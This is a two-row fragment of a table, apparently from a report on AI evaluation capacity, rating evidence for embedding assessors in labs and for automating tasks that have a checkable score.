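| Embedded assessors | Too little access and inside experience outside the labs | Moderate that they find problems, none yet on recruitment |
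| Automation of tasks with a checkable score | Too few people for routine testing | Moderate for saving time, weak for replacing experienced judgment |
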